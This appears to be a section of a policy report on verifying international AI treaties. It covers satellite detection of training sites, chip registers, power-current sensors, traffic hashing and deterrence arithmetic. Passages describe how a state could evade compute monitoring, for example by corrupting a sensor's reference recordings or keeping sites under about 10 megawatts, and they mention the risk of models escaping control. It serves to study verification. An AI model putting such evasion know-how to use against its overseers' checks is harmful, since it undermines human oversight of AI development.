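Training can't be seen from outside, but thousands of chips need a lot of electricity and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how the chance of finding a site depends on its size. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a fairly small building. A program that searches satellite pictures for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every site below that. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

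Electricity records have similar limits. A steady load of 10 megawatts is noticeable, but it could belong to a smelter, a cryptocurrency mine or one of several hundred ordinary data centres. An outsider would also need the electricity company's help, which a government hiding a military project would be very unlikely to allow.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger size would be hard to hide. They caution that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

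Whether satellites could detect a violation therefore depends heavily on the size of the forbidden training run. About 1,600 H100s could reach the limit in MIRI's draft treaty in a week while drawing under two megawatts, so an army could break that limit at a site satellites would probably miss. Competing with the best commercial models takes far more chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts frontier development at close to hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025.

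In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) argue that hiding a large AI training project under the sea is possible but unattractive. Large training runs need constant repairs by hand, which would be harder underwater. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100 chips, the run was interrupted about every three hours. Satellites and ship-tracking could also detect the shipyards and cable-laying vessels during construction. They think a state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

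Research and the use of finished models are much harder to detect than large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the new methods behind two well-known models. No known method could find every group of chips that small. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it. The ministry in the cyber example could run its attack model on a few servers in an ordinary office, and outsiders would see only the attacks.

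### Registering chips

Tracking chips from the factory is easier than searching for the buildings that house them, because few companies make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines essential to chip production. A register would give every new chip a number and record each sale and move until the chip was destroyed.

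Chips could also help prove their location. A chip would exchange coded messages with servers at known places, and the delay would set an upper limit on its distance from each, since no signal travels faster than light. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty hardware mechanisms for readiness and cites an estimate that this one would cost under $1 million over several years.

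Registers work badly for chips that companies have already sold. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Those chips would in principle be enough for ten secret sites of 100,000 chips each. An army that set chips aside before the register opened could keep using them until they wore out.

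A state could also try to train a model on ordinary phones and home computers, but it would need an estimated 5 to 10 percent of all those in the world, too many for any government to use in secret. The estimate comes from Plan A, a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project for a US-Chinese agreement on AI, as reported in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

### Checking what declared chips do

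At a declared data centre, inspectors can count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody adds or swaps any. Ansari considers physical inspection ready to use, but visits take many staff and can't provide continuous coverage. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty for MIRI calls for continuous on-site checks and would let the treaty's governing council disable chips remotely if it can't verify compliance. An army that depended on those chips in wartime would have reason to refuse this.

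Sensors might show whether chips are training a new model or running an old one, which counting the chips doesn't reveal. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power cable of one Nvidia chip and recorded its current while it did permitted work. A program that had learned only from those recordings then flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches containing training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work.

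The method fails if the operator corrupts the original recordings. Kimpson mixed 18 stretches of training into the 340 that set the alarm's threshold. The monitor then missed all of one kind of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong. A military host could try this if it controlled the chips while inspectors made the recordings. The experiment used a small model on a single chip, so nobody knows yet how well the method works across a whole data centre.

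Proof of training would let inspectors check a developer's account of a particular run. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and a record of the training data. Inspectors choose a few intervals, repeat the training for those intervals on computers both sides trust, and see whether they get the same result. If they do, the developer probably trained the model as described. The protocols are unfinished, however, and they would not detect a run that the developer never declared.

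Inspectors may also be able to confirm a fact about a model without seeing the model. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device for this that works roughly as follows:

1. The device sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. It computes a hash of all the traffic, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal what the data say.
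2. Inspectors receive only the hashes. The operator watches the same line and can confirm that nothing else leaves.
3. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility.
4. Computers there check that the data match the hashes and fit the work the operator declared. The inspectors learn the answer but never see the data.

Random sampling makes checking the records practical. If an operator falsified one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 would give a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. But the device only makes it hard to send the results of secret work out through the cables, so somebody must still guard the building against hidden transmitters.

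The table gives readiness and weak points as Ansari or the proposals' authors describe them.

| Method | Readiness | Cost or burden | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | Near-term | Under $1 million over several years for location checks by software | Chips already sold; faked locations |
| Satellites and power records | Usable now for large sites | Power records need the host's cooperation | Unreliable below about 10 megawatts |
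| Physical inspection | Usable now | Many staff | No continuous coverage from visits |
| Current sensors | Tested on one chip | A sensor for each chip | Corrupted reference recordings |
| Proof of training | Needs research | Computers that both sides trust | Unfinished protocols |
| Meters built into chips | Needs research | 18 months to 4 years to develop, about 4 more to spread | No working prototype |
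| Hashing of network traffic | Design stage | A small team for a few months to build a demonstration device | Hidden transmitters; undeclared sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | Little preparation | Loyal or skilful liars |

Ansari points out that the tools a treaty most needs are the least developed. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of checks, each able to verify large-scale AI work by itself. But they expect cheats to evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

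Human sources are the best available way to find a secret military project. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to them and their families. A defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only after it had run for many years. Military laboratories choose their staff partly for loyalty, so informants may be harder to recruit there than in companies.

### A worked example

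The numbers in this example are invented. States A and B agree not to train models above a certain size. Either state would gain 30 points by training one secretly and lose 100 points in sanctions and retaliation if caught. A state that considers nothing else will keep the agreement if its expected loss, 100 points times the chance of detection, is greater than 30 points. Inspectors therefore need a better than 30 percent chance of catching it.

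| Where the state trains | Chance of detection | Cost if caught | Expected cost | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected commercial data centre | 50% | 100 | 50 | 30 | Keeps the agreement |
| Uninspected military site, covered by the treaty | 10% | 100 | 10 | 30 | Cheats |
| Exempt military site | 10% | 0 | 0 | 30 | Trains lawfully |
| Commercial data centre, with a defence contract as an excuse | 50% | 20 | 10 | 30 | Cheats |

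A state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to get caught. Baker and colleagues likewise argue that a verification scheme is only as strong as its weakest part. Better inspection of commercial data centres will therefore not deter a state that can use an uninspected military site.

The last row shows how a military exemption can weaken even the civilian rules. Inspectors still catch the state half the time, but the state can now claim that the forbidden run was defence work. If other governments accept this excuse four times out of five, the average penalty for being caught falls from 100 points to 20, and the state can expect to gain by cheating.

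Suppose states A and B each gain 20 points if both hold back, compared with both training, and either loses 30 if it holds back while the other trains. A does better by holding back only if it puts the chance that B is cheating below 40 percent. If B has uninspected military sites where it would benefit from cheating, A has little reason to think the chance is that low, and B can reason the same way about A. Both will probably train, and each will miss out on the 20 points.

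If the treaty binds only civilian laboratories, both armies may lawfully do the dangerous training themselves. If they do, neither state gets the 20 points, and if each state's companies lose 5 points by obeying the treaty, both states are worse off than with no treaty. But if armies can do only a little of this training, and military projects destroy just a quarter of the 20 points, each state still gains 10 points overall. So a civilian treaty may be worth having, but it loses value as exempt laboratories grow.

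*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models cheating on a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower. If the cheating is caught in time, the only penalty is that the other country resumes training. With Gan's assumed values, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. That risk might be acceptable for a limit on somewhat better cyber models, but not for a limit on superintelligence if MIRI is right about the danger.

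The agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind would at first need 12 months of secret work to overtake the paused leader, but less than six after two years of pause. Inspectors would then have to catch it faster, which costs more, and after about 19 months the monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The values are illustrative, but a closed military sector would presumably raise costs, since spies and satellites would have to replace inspectors.

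### The sceptics' case and the replies

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would sign an AI treaty and cheat. They write that American courts would make American companies obey, while the Communist Party would prevent enforcement in China. They consider meaningful verification "almost impossible" because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see. They also think a slowdown would help China, which is behind. They want the United States to deny China chips and know-how and to develop AI as fast as it can.

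Dodge and Hochberg are right about finished models, which nobody has a good way to inspect. They are less convincing about training. Their own policy relies on controlling chips, which a few companies make, and a register would rely on the same companies. Smuggling is a problem for both. Dodge and Hochberg mention three men whom Singapore charged in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and such chips could as easily supply a secret military site.

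They have a point about unequal enforcement, though it doesn't rule out every agreement. Journalists, courts and disgruntled employees would probably expose an American violation sooner than a Chinese one. The United States would therefore need more inspection in China than China needs in the United States, and might not be satisfied with a treaty that gives both countries equal inspection rights. But as the worked example shows, inspectors don't have to catch every violation to make cheating not worth the risk. The Soviet record on biological weapons doesn't show that inspections fail against a determined cheat either, because the treaty banning those weapons had no inspectors.

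Another objection is that inspection gives away secrets. An article in War on the Rocks argues that each additional assurance of compliance may reveal something of strategic value, while hiding more leaves more doubt. Better AI makes this worse, since software that is good at spotting violations in sensor data is also good at inferring other things from the same data. For example, a power sensor at a cyber command might show a rival that the unit was unusually busy before an attack.

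Hashes and secure facilities can help protect secrets during inspections, as can managed access, which lets a host conceal unrelated secrets. Arms inspectors have also used measurements that reveal one fact and little else. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recalls that inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons to tell banned Soviet SS-20s from permitted SS-25s, which looked the same from outside. But the paper adds that no comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm.

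These methods still require trust, an objection Friedman makes to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Each side would have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring equipment, and the inspectors' promise not to spy. The objection seems right, and the first declaration is probably the hardest part for armed forces, because later checks would not cover any site an army left off the list.

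Sceptics still worry that restraint gives up a lead. Gan's model partly addresses this. In it, the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress by learning from the leader, so it slows down when the leader stops and needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. But the percentage comes from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured it.

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that racing without rules wouldn't make a country secure, even if it stayed ahead for a while. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety gains only a short lead. Dangerous abilities also spread to rivals and criminals, and competition pushes each country to deploy systems it may not be able to control.

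Abiri's argument works best against its main target, governments that drop their own safety rules. Abiri shows that a race may be dangerous for the winner, but gives no reason to expect a rival to keep a treaty. A sceptic could also reply that a few months' lead is worth a lot if the newest model can break into networks that the last one couldn't. People who mainly fear the rival will still want to race, because they accept less risk of being cheated than people who mainly fear the models.

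Governments can develop and test these checks before settling that argument. The think tank IFP recommends using the US-Chinese dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures. It reports that in July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. A practical obstacle is that neither the US nor the Chinese government has an institution clearly in charge of judging frontier risks, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out.

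### Which red lines need inspection

Inspection matters most where a state would gain a lot by breaking a limit that others keep. The clearest case is limits on training ever more capable models, including models that improve themselves. These limits are also the easiest to check, as long as the forbidden work needs many thousands of chips. But better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability, so a limit that inspectors can enforce today may be unenforceable in a few years.

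A ban on autonomous cyberattacks also needs inspection, but inspectors can't watch every server that might run an attack model, so they would have to stop such models during training. That could work while armies buy them from a few commercial laboratories, provided that the treaty doesn't exempt suppliers. Limits on models that help design biological or chemical weapons are similarly hard to check. Inspectors could test a large model in a secure facility, but might never hear of a small specialised one. Limits on autonomous weapons are even harder to check, because an army can change a drone's autonomy with a software update.

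Other red lines, such as human control of nuclear launches, mainly protect the state that obeys them. In the worked example, a secret model was worth 30 points. If a government thought the model might escape and put the expected damage to itself at 25 points, the gain would fall to 5, and even a 10 percent chance of detection would deter it. Limits on self-replication and on systems that people can't shut down could therefore rest partly on mutual interest. But a general who trusts the laboratory's precautions may put the damage at 2 points and would then go ahead with the model, so mutual interest is a less reliable basis for these limits than for the nuclear rule.

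A government that conducts mass surveillance of its own citizens usually does no direct harm to a rival, so the rival has little reason to pay for inspections or to retaliate. Compliance with limits on this surveillance would depend mostly on domestic courts and on people inside the agencies who are willing to report abuses.
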